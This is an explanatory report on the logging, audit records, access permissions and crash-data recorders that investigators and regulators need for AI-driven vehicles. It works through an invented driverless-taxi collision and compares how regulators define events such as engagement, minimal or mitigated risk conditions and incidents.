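# Logging, Auditability and Access Permissions for AI in Safety-Critical Transport

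## What are logs, audits and permissions, and why does AI in transport need them?

A log is a time-ordered record of the events, inputs, outputs or commands in a system. An audit is an independent check of such records, and a permission is a rule that lets a named person, program or role read, command or change something. Banks, hospitals and airlines relied on all three long before vehicles used artificial intelligence (AI). In transport they matter most after something has gone wrong, because investigators have to work out from records what the machine did and who authorised it. The kinds of records older vehicles keep leave out much of what investigators need when part of the machine learned its behaviour from data.

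AI is used both in vehicles and in the infrastructure that directs them. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a white paper for the US Department of Transportation, distinguishes the AI component, which carries out one task such as recognising objects, from the AI-enabled system around it, such as a car or a traffic management system. Its examples of automation range from lane following, train control and aircraft autopilots, where a human shares the work, to driverless taxis. Automation does not require AI. An autopilot can run entirely on rules that engineers wrote by hand and can read back, whereas a learned component gets its behaviour from training on data. The paper's examples of AI safety hazards are perception errors, in which the software misses a pedestrian, misjudges the vehicle's location or misreads the lanes.

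The usual terms for automation in road vehicles come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. The standard sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, known as driver assistance, the system steers, brakes or accelerates while a human supervises and remains the driver. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task while it is on, including watching the road and reacting to what appears there, though at Level 3 a person must be ready to take over on request. SAE International assigns these roles based on the system's design, even if the person doesn't do their part, so someone who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver.

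An ADS below Level 5 also has a limited operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for. SAE International gives the example of a truck that carries parts from a port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, on specified roads and only in daylight. Terminology is looser outside the standard. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) found no single term for people's interactions with AI systems, and found that some terms have several meanings.

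### An invented incident

Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling along a city street on a wet evening, inside its ODD and with its ADS on. The software cannot identify a pale object in the lane, and the car brakes to a stop. Eight seconds later, the car sends camera images to a remote assistant in another city, with a query about whether it is safe to drive over the object. The assistant sees an empty bag and answers yes. The car moves off and hits a cyclist who was passing it and cutting back in front, and the cyclist breaks a collarbone. Two nights earlier, the manufacturer had installed a new version of the perception software, which turns sensor data into a list of objects. Over the following week, four people open the files from that evening.

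Apart from the cyclist, this is close to an example that SAE International uses to illustrate remote assistance: a vehicle stops for an object, and a distant human recognises it through the cameras as an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. In remote assistance the human supplies information or advice while the ADS keeps driving, whereas in remote driving the human steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. So in the invented case the ADS still had to detect cyclists, and the assistant had answered a question about a bag. If the question on the screen had been "Is the way clear?", the same "yes" would have meant something different. Only a stored copy of the question can show which one the assistant saw.

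An inquiry into the collision would need at least these records:

| Question | Record that would answer it | Where it would probably sit |
|---|---|---|
| What did the car sense? | Camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data from before the stop until after the impact | In the car, with some of it copied to the operator |
| What did the software decide? | The objects it detected and how it classed them, the path it chose, the commands it sent to the brakes, motor and steering, and whether the ADS was on and inside its ODD | In the car |
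| Which software ran? | The version of each trained model, the settings and the map, with the date of the last update and the name of whoever approved it | In the car and in the manufacturer's release system |
| Who answered? | The assistant's individual account, the images and question on the screen, the answer, and the time of each | At the operator's control centre |
| Who later opened the files? | A list of every reader, with times and any copies or changes they made | In the storage system |

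No single device holds all of this, so working out the order of events depends on the devices' clocks agreeing. If the control centre's clock runs two seconds ahead of the car's, the car may appear to have moved off before the assistant answered.

### Logs and audits

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, broadly defines a log as a record of the events within an organisation's systems and networks. Four rows of the table clearly fit that definition. The last row records how the other logs are used, and it fits NIST's definition of an *audit log*, which covers accesses to a system as well as the operations that people and programs perform on it. Without this record, nobody could later show that an employee who opened the camera files on the night of the crash had only looked at them.

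An audit can happen without a crash, because an auditor starts from a rule and looks for departures from it, rather than working backwards from one event as an investigator does. NIST's *audit* entry describes an independent review of records and activities, which can be internal or external, to see whether controls are adequate and whether people followed policy. In the month before the collision, an auditor at the taxi company might have checked whether every answer to a stopped car came from a trained assistant's own account, or whether each new perception model had passed its approval step before it reached the cars.

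Auditability is the degree to which someone outside the operating team can make such checks from the records. Keeping more data does not necessarily improve it. A company could keep every camera frame in a format that only its own tools open, so an outsider could not read the files. It could also let a whole shift of assistants share one login, so the records would show exactly when the answer to the taxi was sent but not who sent it.

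### Three kinds of permission

Permissions in a transport system fall into three groups, and problems arise when one account holds all of them. Permission to read records lets someone view camera footage or the record of the assistant's session. Permission to command lets someone act on a vehicle in service, from responding to a request from its software to driving it remotely. Permission to change software lets someone replace a trained model, alter a setting or install an update.

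These permissions differ greatly in the damage they can allow. Someone with read-only access cannot move the car, but can expose passengers' faces or leak evidence. An assistant's wrong answer affects one car for a few seconds. A faulty model can affect every car in the fleet until someone notices, and the fault may not show on most streets. In the invented incident, the assistant needed permission to see live images from one car and answer one question, but not to install software or view last month's footage.

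That reasoning is the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the permissions its task needs. NIST's *least privilege* entry applies it both to users and to processes that act on their behalf. This matters in an automated fleet because programs issue many of the commands and make many of the changes. An update service that can write to every car has a more dangerous permission than any human assistant. CSF Tools' *03.01.05*, a copy of a NIST security control, incorporates an older requirement to separate what ordinary users do from system management. For a taxi fleet, that supports strictly separating permission to respond to a car's request from permission to alter the car's software.

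Least privilege is hard to apply because whoever sets the permissions must know in advance what each task requires, and emergencies are hard to foresee. An assistant who may only answer "yes" or "no" cannot stop a car on noticing a cyclist that the software has missed, so a narrow permission could remove a safeguard. The operator might reasonably add a stop command and still withhold steering. In either case, the log has to show which commands the assistant had available, because a failure to stop the car means little if the assistant had no stop command.

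### Why speed and control positions no longer suffice

A car's crash recorder, called an event data recorder (EDR), stores a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash. In the invented incident, its data on speed and control positions would show a stationary car, gentle acceleration, sharp braking and an impact. In an ordinary car, such data helps an investigator a great deal, because it shows what the driver did with the pedals and wheel, and the investigator can ask the driver or witnesses what the driver saw.

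The same trace from the taxi could result from several different failures. Rain on a lens may have hidden the cyclist from the camera, which would call for a better or cleaner sensor. The perception model may have classed a cyclist clearly visible in the image as part of a parked van, which would call for new training data. Or the software may have detected the cyclist but wrongly predicted that the bicycle would slow down, which would call for a change to the software that predicts movement. Speed and brake position are not enough to identify which failure occurred. With hand-written rules, an engineer could read the code and work out how it would treat a given input. A trained model contains no line of code about cyclists beside parked vans, so the engineer needs the input, the model's output at that moment, and the exact version of the model.

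The version matters because manufacturers replace models. If engineers test the current model on the old images and it detects the cyclist, that doesn't establish whether the model running that night did. Replay has limits even with the right version. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body with 69 member countries, states a little too broadly that machine-learning systems may behave differently even when they receive the same sensor inputs. A trained network that has stopped learning will normally give the same output, or very nearly, for identical numbers. But in a moving car, small differences in timing can change which frames the software processes together, and the effects can build up. The output that the car stored at the time is therefore better evidence than a later replay.

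*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) proposes a fuller record. In principle, a vehicle could log every decision by safety-relevant software, along with the software version, the synchronised inputs, and tags for the operational design domain and operating mode, though the paper notes that this may not always be practicable. Better storage alone would also leave another problem that the paper raises. When a safety monitor brakes the car, the braking changes what happens next, so a safe outcome does not prove that the car needed to brake. An analyst has to use data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct the path the car would have taken without it. Finding out whether the taxi should have stopped for the bag at all would require the same reconstruction.

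Cameras and lidar produce more data than most vehicles can keep, so designers let certain events trigger a detailed recording. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a test vehicle with two perception models, one using camera images and the other lidar. One monitor checked whether their outputs disagreed. A second detected scenes unlike those in the model's development data. When it found one, it triggered an emergency stop and a recording, which the engineers then used to retrain the perception model. This method works well for capturing unfamiliar scenes, but less well for capturing confident mistakes in ordinary ones. If the taxi's software had missed the cyclist in a scene that looked routine, a monitor for unfamiliar scenes might not have saved any data before the impact.

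Regulators have begun to ask for more data than an EDR holds. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN vehicle standards forum approved rules requiring automated vehicles to carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The UN Regulation among them is not yet in force. Under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying treaty object by the end of January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a May drafting proposal to record visual images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. The site also lists February proposals on recording "detected objects".

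### Four users of the same record

Safety investigators want to know why the collision happened and how to prevent another. In aviation, *Annex 13* (2024), the accident investigation standard of the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), makes prevention the sole objective and excludes apportioning blame or liability. An investigator on the taxi case would therefore examine factors such as the wording on the assistant's screen, the number of other cars waiting for an answer and the reason for the recent update, whether or not anyone had broken a rule.

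A court has to decide questions of blame and liability, which the safety investigator leaves aside. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) required proceedings over these questions to be separate from the safety investigation. If the injured cyclist sued, the court would need records that tie actions to particular people and companies, such as records of who approved the new model and whose account sent the answer. It would also need grounds to trust the files, so the list of people who opened them would be part of the evidence. The court would have to find facts to a legal standard of proof while an opposing party looked for gaps, whereas an investigator may accept a probable explanation that points to a useful repair.

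Regulators treat a single collision mainly as a possible sign of a defect in many vehicles. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, issued by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash. These include crashes in which the vehicle hits a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist. Comparing companies requires records in a common form, but NHTSA warns that recording capability varies widely between manufacturers. NHTSA also does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so a higher crash count may only reflect a larger fleet. The International Transport Forum recommends that incident data be accompanied by distances travelled, driving environments and information on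 the system's capabilities.

The manufacturer's engineers want the most data, because they need the raw sensor input, the model version and the software's intermediate outputs to reproduce the fault. They have the least use for names, including the assistant's. They also want to repair the fault quickly, which can cause problems for everyone else if the repair overwrites the only copy of the model that was running. The engineers are often the first to see any data. NHTSA notes that some manufacturers have large amounts of crash data almost immediately because their vehicles transmit it. The other three may therefore begin with whatever the company has kept and chooses, or is obliged, to hand over.

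## Do engineers, regulators and investigators use the same words?

The files a company hands over after a crash already contain labels, such as "automation off" or "near miss", that someone chose by applying a definition. Definitions of terms for the technology itself mostly match. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US trade group for carmakers and their suppliers, commented on the draft of the UN's global rules for automated driving and found many of the core definitions, including those of an automated driving system (ADS) and an operational design domain (ODD), in line with existing standards. There is much less agreement on how to define events, and those definitions determine what companies record and what regulators count.

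### Who was driving?

US regulators use "engaged" more broadly than its ordinary meaning of "switched on". NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) counts an ADS or a Level 2 assistance system as engaged if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before a crash until the crash ended. A system also counts as engaged if the driver tried to switch it on during that window and the attempt failed. Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, list a revised meaning of "engaged" among the changes that took effect on 15 May 2023, so a trend line that crosses that date combines counts made under two definitions.

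An engineer may use "disengagement" for any occasion when the system is switched off. For years, California used the word in its road-test rules only for cases where the technology failed or where safety required the test driver to take over at once. A test driver calmly switching the system off at a motorway exit did not count under those rules.

The UN texts use "deactivation" for a procedure that takes time. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council pointed out in September 2026 that the text does not clearly define when a system-initiated deactivation begins, according to summaries on GlobalAutoRegs. They proposed that an early notice to the user should not count as the start. They also want the ADS to give up control gradually as the person takes over, and to take back some control if the car becomes unsafe. Both would be acting on the controls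 during such a handover, so a single on/off flag would describe it badly. The drafting group has also postponed work on the change from an ADS to driver assistance, according to a spring list on GlobalAutoRegs. After that change the ADS is off, but the car may still steer itself while a person supervises.

"Fallback" has a similar problem. Standardland's *fallback*, an entry in an online glossary of standards terms, covers two responses to a system failure or a departure from the ODD: a person takes over the driving, or the ADS brings the vehicle to a low-risk state. A log entry that contains only the word "fallback" therefore doesn't show whether the person or the ADS acted. The UN texts divide ADS features into ADSF-1, which can rely on a person to take over, and ADSF-2, which cannot. In SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal to the UN drafting group, a vehicle with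 an ADSF-2 feature may carry a human user, but that person has no part in the feature's fallback.

ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary for AI in general, adds another mismatch. It calls a system "automated" if it works without human intervention under specified conditions, and reserves "autonomous" for systems that can change their own intended domain of use or their goals without outside control. Under these definitions, a driverless taxi confined to its ODD is automated, even if its maker advertises it as autonomous. The UN drafters also preferred "automated", but for a different reason. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated driving* (2020) records that they discouraged "autonomous" as misleading.

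### Assistance that switches off two seconds before impact

Suppose a driver is using a Level 2 assistance system on a motorway at 100 km/h, and the traffic ahead has stopped. The system has been on for ten minutes. Four seconds before impact the car shows a warning, and two seconds before impact the assistance switches off. The driver brakes half a second before the car hits the last vehicle in the queue, and the air bags inflate.

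Analysts can classify the same crash differently when a Level 2 system switches off two seconds before impact. An analyst who uses the vehicle's state at impact will record manual driving, while one who reads the recorder's transition flags, which time-stamp each change of mode, will record assisted driving that ended just before the crash. Under the US rule the system was engaged, because it was on for the first 28 of the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA also requires a Level 2 crash to meet a severity condition before it is reportable, and this crash does because an air bag inflated.

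All three descriptions are accurate, but the first, "manual driving", is misleading because readers would attribute the crash to a driver who had almost no chance to prevent it. At 100 km/h a car covers about 56 metres in two seconds. A driver who needs a second and a half to react has half a second left to brake, which reduces the car's speed by roughly 15 km/h.

Small changes to the story separate the three methods further:

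| What happened | State at impact | Transition flags | US 30-second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance switched off 2 seconds before impact | Off | On, then off at 2 seconds | Engaged |
| Driver tried to switch it on 10 seconds before impact and the car refused | Off | None, unless the car logs refusals | Engaged |
| Assistance switched off 31 seconds before impact | Off | On, then off at 31 seconds | Not engaged |

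Transition flags carry the most information, but the record needs the reason for each change as well as its time. The same flag at two seconds could mean that the driver, having already seen the queue, switched the assistance off by braking, or that the software switched it off itself and left the driver to deal with a situation that was already dangerous. The car might not keep such flags at all. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* lists activation and deactivation among the events that a recorder must time-stamp, but it concerns automated driving systems. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets separate rules for driver assistance.

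The US window is deliberately wide. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA kept it at 30 seconds to allow for the time a handover takes and for mode confusion, in which a driver is unsure whether the automation is on. The agency added that a new threshold could make it harder to compare trends with earlier years. It invited more data on the threshold because it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

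At 100 km/h, a car travels more than 800 metres in the 30-second window. A crash is still counted if the driver took control 25 seconds before impact and drove nearly 700 metres alone, so the total does not show how many crashes automation caused. NHTSA describes the reports as an early warning of defects and says they do not support like-for-like comparisons between technologies. A long window makes sense for early warning, because NHTSA estimates that a company needs about two hours to prepare a report, whereas a defect could stay on the road for months if the crashes it caused were labelled "manual".

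### From "minimal" to "mitigated" risk

When an ADS cannot continue a trip, it normally tries to stop the vehicle somewhere acceptable. Engineers have long called the result a minimal risk condition. The UN rules adopted in June 2026 call it a mitigated risk condition, and both terms are abbreviated as MRC.

"Mitigated" fits the definitions better than the old term "minimal", which implies that the vehicle has reached the lowest possible risk. Definitions had moved away from that idea some years before the name changed. In January 2020, BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British Standards Institution's vocabulary for connected and automated vehicles, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". In June it described a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. A car crawling along the hard shoulder towards an exit might have met the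 January definition, but not the June one, which required it to stop. FAME's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from a shared European taxonomy, also requires a stopped vehicle and a reduced risk.

In May 2026 the drafters were still replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in an annex to the global text, according to GlobalAutoRegs. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) uses the older term. An investigator who searches a fleet's records for only one of these phrases may miss cases recorded under the other.

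The new name also does not specify how good the stop has to be. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguished two meanings that engineers had conflated. The *attainable* condition is the best that the ADS can reach given its limits and faults. The *expected* condition is what the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings would allow, ignoring the limits of the ADS. If a fault prevents an ADS from changing lanes and it stops in the middle lane of a motorway although the hard shoulder is empty, it has reached the attainable condition but not the expected one. SAE International's standard matched the attainable meaning, so an operator could log this stop as an achieved MRC.

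That ambiguity affects what regulators hear about. In an April 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, SAE noted that the UN text requires no report when a vehicle reaches an MRC in an unsafe place or conflicts with other traffic on the way. A company could report no failures to reach an MRC while its cars stopped in live lanes. Under proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle is expected to stop fully with the parking brake on, but the guidance also notes that the driving performance requirements specify neither the end state nor how the vehicle reaches it. An April paper on GlobalAutoRegs recommended dropping a planned explanation of how the duty differs between ADSF-1 and ADSF-2 vehicles, because the drafters had not fully explored the question. In September the United Kingdom still listed the definition of an MRC, and what to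 record after one, as open questions.

Some stops don't count as a minimal risk condition (MRC). The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) describes an automated driving system (ADS) that loses its backup power after a first power failure. The ADS can no longer reach an MRC, so a separate "failure mitigation strategy" has to handle the vehicle. A driver behind may be unable to tell this stop from an MRC. Recording the type of stop would be more useful than labelling it an MRC, and ISO's standard already classifies stops, starting with straight stops and in-lane stops.

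### Accident, incident, occurrence

NHTSA defines a "crash" as any physical impact with another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. A car can be involved in a crash without touching anything if its braking or steering contributes to someone else's collision. ICAO's Annex 13 sets a higher threshold for aviation. It reserves "accident" for death, serious injury, substantial damage to the aircraft, or an aircraft that is missing or inaccessible, and it excludes damage limited to parts such as wing tips. An "incident" is any other occurrence that affects or could affect safety. European Union rail law defines an "accident" as a sudden unwanted event with harmful consequences, and an "incident" as any other occurrence that affects the safety of railway operations.

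The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, published its own terms in 2024. In an "AI incident", the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. If harm has not happened but plausibly could, the event is an "AI hazard". So the same two events, with an AI system at fault in each, get these names:

| Event | US road order | ICAO, aviation | EU rail law | OECD |
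|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss, no damage or injury | Not a crash | Incident, or serious incident if an accident was highly probable | Incident | AI hazard |
| Light contact that dents a panel | Crash | Incident, if it affected safety | Accident, if a dent counts as harmful | AI incident |

Adding up "incidents" across these sources would mix near misses with actual harm. The US road figures would not include near misses, because NHTSA declined in May 2026 to require reports of them, citing the burden on industry.

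The UN rules use "occurrence" for events in service and single out "significant" and "critical" ones. UN News reported that the rules require manufacturers to monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, so the choice of threshold matters. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that the draft thresholds were too broad, because "medical attention" could include getting a bandage at a pharmacy and a "tow away" could follow from minor damage to a sensor. The Alliance wanted thresholds that match the US order. That would narrow the injury test, because NHTSA looks for transport to a hospital, but it would do little about towing, since the US order also makes a tow-away reportable when the vehicle has an ADS.

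"AI incident" is also hard to define because people disagree about what counts as AI. Bach and colleagues cite a BSI report that found eight different definitions of AI in documents from international and national bodies. ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI systems but has no test for whether one has caused an incident. If the assistance in the motorway example ran on hand-written rules, one database might list the crash and another might leave it out.

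### Shared vocabularies and a common incident form

Standards bodies have tried to set common definitions. BSI's entry on minimal risk comes from BSI Flex 1890, a free vocabulary for connected and automated mobility. BSI revises it often and keeps older definitions available with their dates, so an investigator can look up what a term meant when an engineer used it. ISO 34501 defines terms for test scenarios for automated driving systems. It is more useful for describing the situation before a crash, such as a vehicle cutting in, than for classifying the crash.

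Even within one UN forum, two groups drafted separate terms for automated driving. A third group was merging them into a single list in July 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October 2026, the United Kingdom proposed setting categories for remote support first and writing definitions afterwards. It sorted the existing terms into remote termination, fleet management, remote assistance and remote driving.

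Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, proposed a common form instead. They compared two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, and found their structures incompatible. Their schema has 30 fields, the last four of which stay hidden from the public:

| Group | Fields |
|---|---|
| Event | ID, title, summary, date, locations, affected parties, sectors, issues, link to a description or news article |
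| AI application | Name, version, technology, purpose, deployer, developer, transparency |
| Assessment | Severity, causes |
| Harm | Physical, environmental, property, psychological, reputational, economic, legal or regulatory, human rights |
| Submission | Submitter's name and email address, news source, extra information |

Six of these were missing from both databases: version, severity, causes, and harm to property, mental health and human rights. The version field alone would benefit transport. But Agarwal and Nene designed their categories of failure for sectors such as telecommunications and energy, so the form has no field for whether automation was engaged, when it switched off, whether the vehicle was inside its ODD or whether a remote human was involved. The two seconds in the motorway example would have to go into the free-text summary, where nobody could tally them across incidents.

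Even with a common reporting form, people can disagree about which incidents belong in the database. Agarwal and Nene criticise AIAAIC for listing smog from a data centre's gas turbines, which they attribute to the building rather than to any AI application. They also doubt that a copyright lawsuit over training data fits the OECD definition, but they seem to be wrong, because the definition expressly includes breaches of laws that protect intellectual property. Their second paper, *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (2025), finds that AI incident reporting in most jurisdictions has neither a legal mandate nor a standard taxonomy. Transport is better off, with several mandatory schemes, each with its own vocabulary.

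### Would a mapping be enough?

A single vocabulary for every mode of transport would erase distinctions that people rely on, though it would make databases easier to search. Annex 13 requires an investigation when an event meets its definition of "accident". If aviation adopted the US road definition of a crash, agencies would have to investigate every scraped wing tip. Many of the minor road collisions that NHTSA collects would no longer count under the aviation threshold. Railways also track trains that pass a stop signal without permission, even when no harm results, and a general word such as "incident" would make those warning signs harder to find.

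The usual proposal is to let each mode keep its own terms and publish a mapping between them. Where one category sits inside another, the mapping works only from the narrower to the broader. Anyone taken to hospital for treatment has received medical attention, so an injury that meets the US test would also meet the one in the UN draft. An injury that meets the UN test might not meet the US one, because "medical attention" could mean a bandage from a pharmacy. Mapping also costs money. The Alliance complained that companies would have to show compliance twice, in different terminology, for much the same subject matter.

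A mapping cannot supply facts that are missing from the record. If a file contains only "assistance off at impact", NHTSA cannot use it to determine whether the system was on 20 seconds earlier. If the file holds the time and cause of each mode change, an analyst can apply the US definition, a European one, or a future one. The same goes for where the vehicle stopped and what treatment an injured person received. With these facts recorded, a mapping is probably enough for most comparisons between modes, provided that each label also carries the date of its definition.

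Shared terms are still useful within a single mode of transport, but they do not guarantee consistent use. The companies that report to NHTSA all use SAE International's levels, yet NHTSA found that some had classified Level 2 systems as ADS, and others had classified ADS as Level 2. It is now working with them to correct the data. NHTSA has also changed how its charts classify crashes. They used to count a crash under ADS if the vehicle was equipped with one, but now go by the system engaged before the crash. If a car has both systems and crashes with only Level 2 assistance engaged, the crash can therefore move from the ADS chart to the Level 2 chart.

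## What must an automated vehicle record?

Regulators have developed two kinds of recorder for road vehicles. The event data recorder (EDR) stores data for reconstructing impacts. The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) originally logged changes of control, which would establish whether automation was on two seconds before a crash. In 2026 the UN's drafters extended it to cover what the automated driving system (ADS) perceived around a collision, including camera images.

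### The crash-triggered recorder

In the United States, Part 563 of the federal motor vehicle regulations sets the minimum data that an event data recorder (EDR) must capture in a light vehicle, but it does not require carmakers to fit one. The original rule required five seconds of pre-crash speed, accelerator and brake data, at two samples a second. In December 2024, NHTSA raised this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second for later vehicles.

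UN Regulation 160 is the counterpart for passenger cars and light vans. The EDR continuously writes data to temporary memory and overwrites it. When a trigger fires, the EDR saves the data to memory that survives a loss of power. *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists four triggers:

- The car's forward speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds.
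- Its sideways speed changes by the same amount in the same time.
- A restraint that nobody can reset, such as an air bag, activates.
- A device that protects people outside the car, such as a pop-up bonnet, activates.

The EDR's permanent memory must have room for at least three events. Once it is full, a new event normally replaces the oldest, unless the EDR locked that one because an air bag or external protection device deployed. The record of a minor collision can therefore be lost if the car later records a few more events.

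The Regulation leaves out the vehicle's identification number, its location, the driver's identity, and the date and time of the event. Its definition of event data also excludes audio and video. To link a file to a particular crash, an investigator can compare the ignition counts at the event and at the download, which show how many times someone had switched the car on. If the two numbers are close, the event was recent. The Regulation doesn't require carmakers to add sensors, but if a fitted sensor had failed, the EDR must record the failure.

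### Why hitting a cyclist may leave no record

Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist barely slows a car, because the car is so much heavier. Suppose a 2,000 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, and the two end up moving at the same speed. By conservation of momentum, the car loses 90/2,090 of the closing speed, or about 4%. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, that is just over 2 km/h. The impact alone would reach the 8 km/h threshold only at a closing speed of about 186 km/h.

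Braking adds to the change in speed, but not always enough to trigger the EDR. Emergency braking at 1 g, close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road, reduces speed by about 5 km/h in 150 milliseconds. The impact at 50 km/h brings the total change to roughly 7.5 km/h, which is still below the trigger threshold.

*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) also concludes that a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may not trigger an EDR, because EDRs typically record only crashes severe enough to deploy air bags. Chen and Hynd work for TRL, the British transport research company that advised the UK government on what a DSSAD should record. Regulation 160 sets a lower speed threshold than air bag deployment, but the arithmetic shows why this makes little difference in a collision with a cyclist.

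The trigger for external protection devices helps only on cars that have such a device, which the Regulation doesn't require. Manufacturers also usually set pop-up bonnets not to deploy at walking pace.

A proposed update to Regulation 160 would partly close the gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft would also trigger recording when the automatic emergency braking system commands braking. A car that automatically braked for a cyclist would then save data however light the impact. But the new trigger would not work if the car failed to detect the cyclist, which is when investigators most need a record. The change would also take effect slowly, since the draft's transitional provisions run to September 2033.

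### From changes of control to a second recorder

Germany first sought to establish whether the driver or the system was in control. Its 2017 amendment to the Road Traffic Act requires cars with highly or fully automated functions to store the time and satellite position in three situations: when control passes between the driver and the system, when the system asks the driver to take over, and when the system has a technical fault. The holder must delete the data after six months, or after three years if the car was in a crash. The amendment does not require speed, braking data or images, which are more useful for finding out what went wrong than for deciding who was driving.

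UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, applied much the same idea to automated lane keeping. Doherty (2021), in slides on the UN group that drafts recorder rules, lists the regulation's DSSAD requirements and the new EDR regulation as separate outcomes of the group's work. Under Regulation 157, the recorder logs the date and time, to the second, of events such as activation, deactivation, a request to take over, an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision or a severe failure. It must also be possible to identify the software in the car at the time. An investigator could establish from these records that the system asked for a takeover before a crash and that the driver did not respond, but not whether the system had detected the obstacle.

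### When do the 2026 rules take effect?

WP.29, the UN vehicle standards forum, voted on two texts at its session of 22–26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The texts contain nearly the same recorder rules but take effect in different ways. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, which requires authorities to approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

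In early December 2026, Regulation 185 is not yet in force, so no manufacturer can hold an approval under it. The June vote did not complete its adoption. The period for objections under the United Nations notice runs until about 30 January 2027, and the Regulation would enter into force on the day it counts as adopted. Even then, a country can accept the Regulation and give notice that it will not start applying it on that date. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from CLEPA, the European association of car parts suppliers, expected entry into force in late 2026 or early 2027, but only early 2027 is now possible. UN News reported that the regulation would enter into force about a month after its report, which does not fit either procedure.

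GTR 26 has no comparable date. It has existed since June, but it binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a vote in favour formally establishes a global regulation, and each member country is then expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of it. A country that cannot adopt it explains why in writing. China is among the first countries to act on GTR 26. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, cites the industry ministry's statement that a mandatory Chinese safety standard, due to take effect on 1 July 2027, covers the regulation's core technical requirements.

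### Inside the 2026 recorder annex

The recorder rules are in Annex 8 of Regulation 185 and Annex 6 of GTR 26. They grew out of *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD): Guidance document* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2025), which WP.29 endorsed in June 2025. One layer of recording runs whenever the ADS is in use, and a second depends on a triggering event.

The first layer is time-stamped events. GlobalAutoRegs summarises them as the activation and deactivation of a feature, exits from the operational design domain (ODD), and fallback responses. Chen and Hynd's list also includes severe faults, takeover requests, and anything the ADS did to prevent a takeover it classified as unsafe. These entries take up little memory and accumulate even on trips when nothing goes wrong.

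The second layer starts with a triggering event, such as a collision. The 2026 rules tie some thresholds to the EDR's triggers, but they also include a "detected collision". This is an improvement for cyclists, because a collision can count even if it doesn't slow the car by 8 km/h. But if a wing mirror brushes a cyclist and no sensor or software registers it as a collision, the recorder saves only the time-stamped events.

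After a trigger, the recorder saves time-series data, which are repeated measurements of the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors over a fixed interval. To propose which measurements to include, TRL first listed the data that automated vehicles already produce. Its collision investigators then separated the "must haves" from the "nice to haves", and the team wrote a specification for each priority item that tried to limit the recording burden on manufacturers. The team also used invented incidents to show why each item was necessary, checking whether the data would reveal a mismatch between the ADS's planned actions, its actual actions, and the manufacturer's claims in its safety case.

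That comparison requires a record of the objects the vehicle detected, so that an investigator can tell a failure to detect a cyclist from a wrong prediction of how the cyclist would move. The European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK proposed wording on detected objects and the precision of the data in a February 2026 paper listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026). That month the drafting group approved definitions of detected objects and the parameters for recording them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

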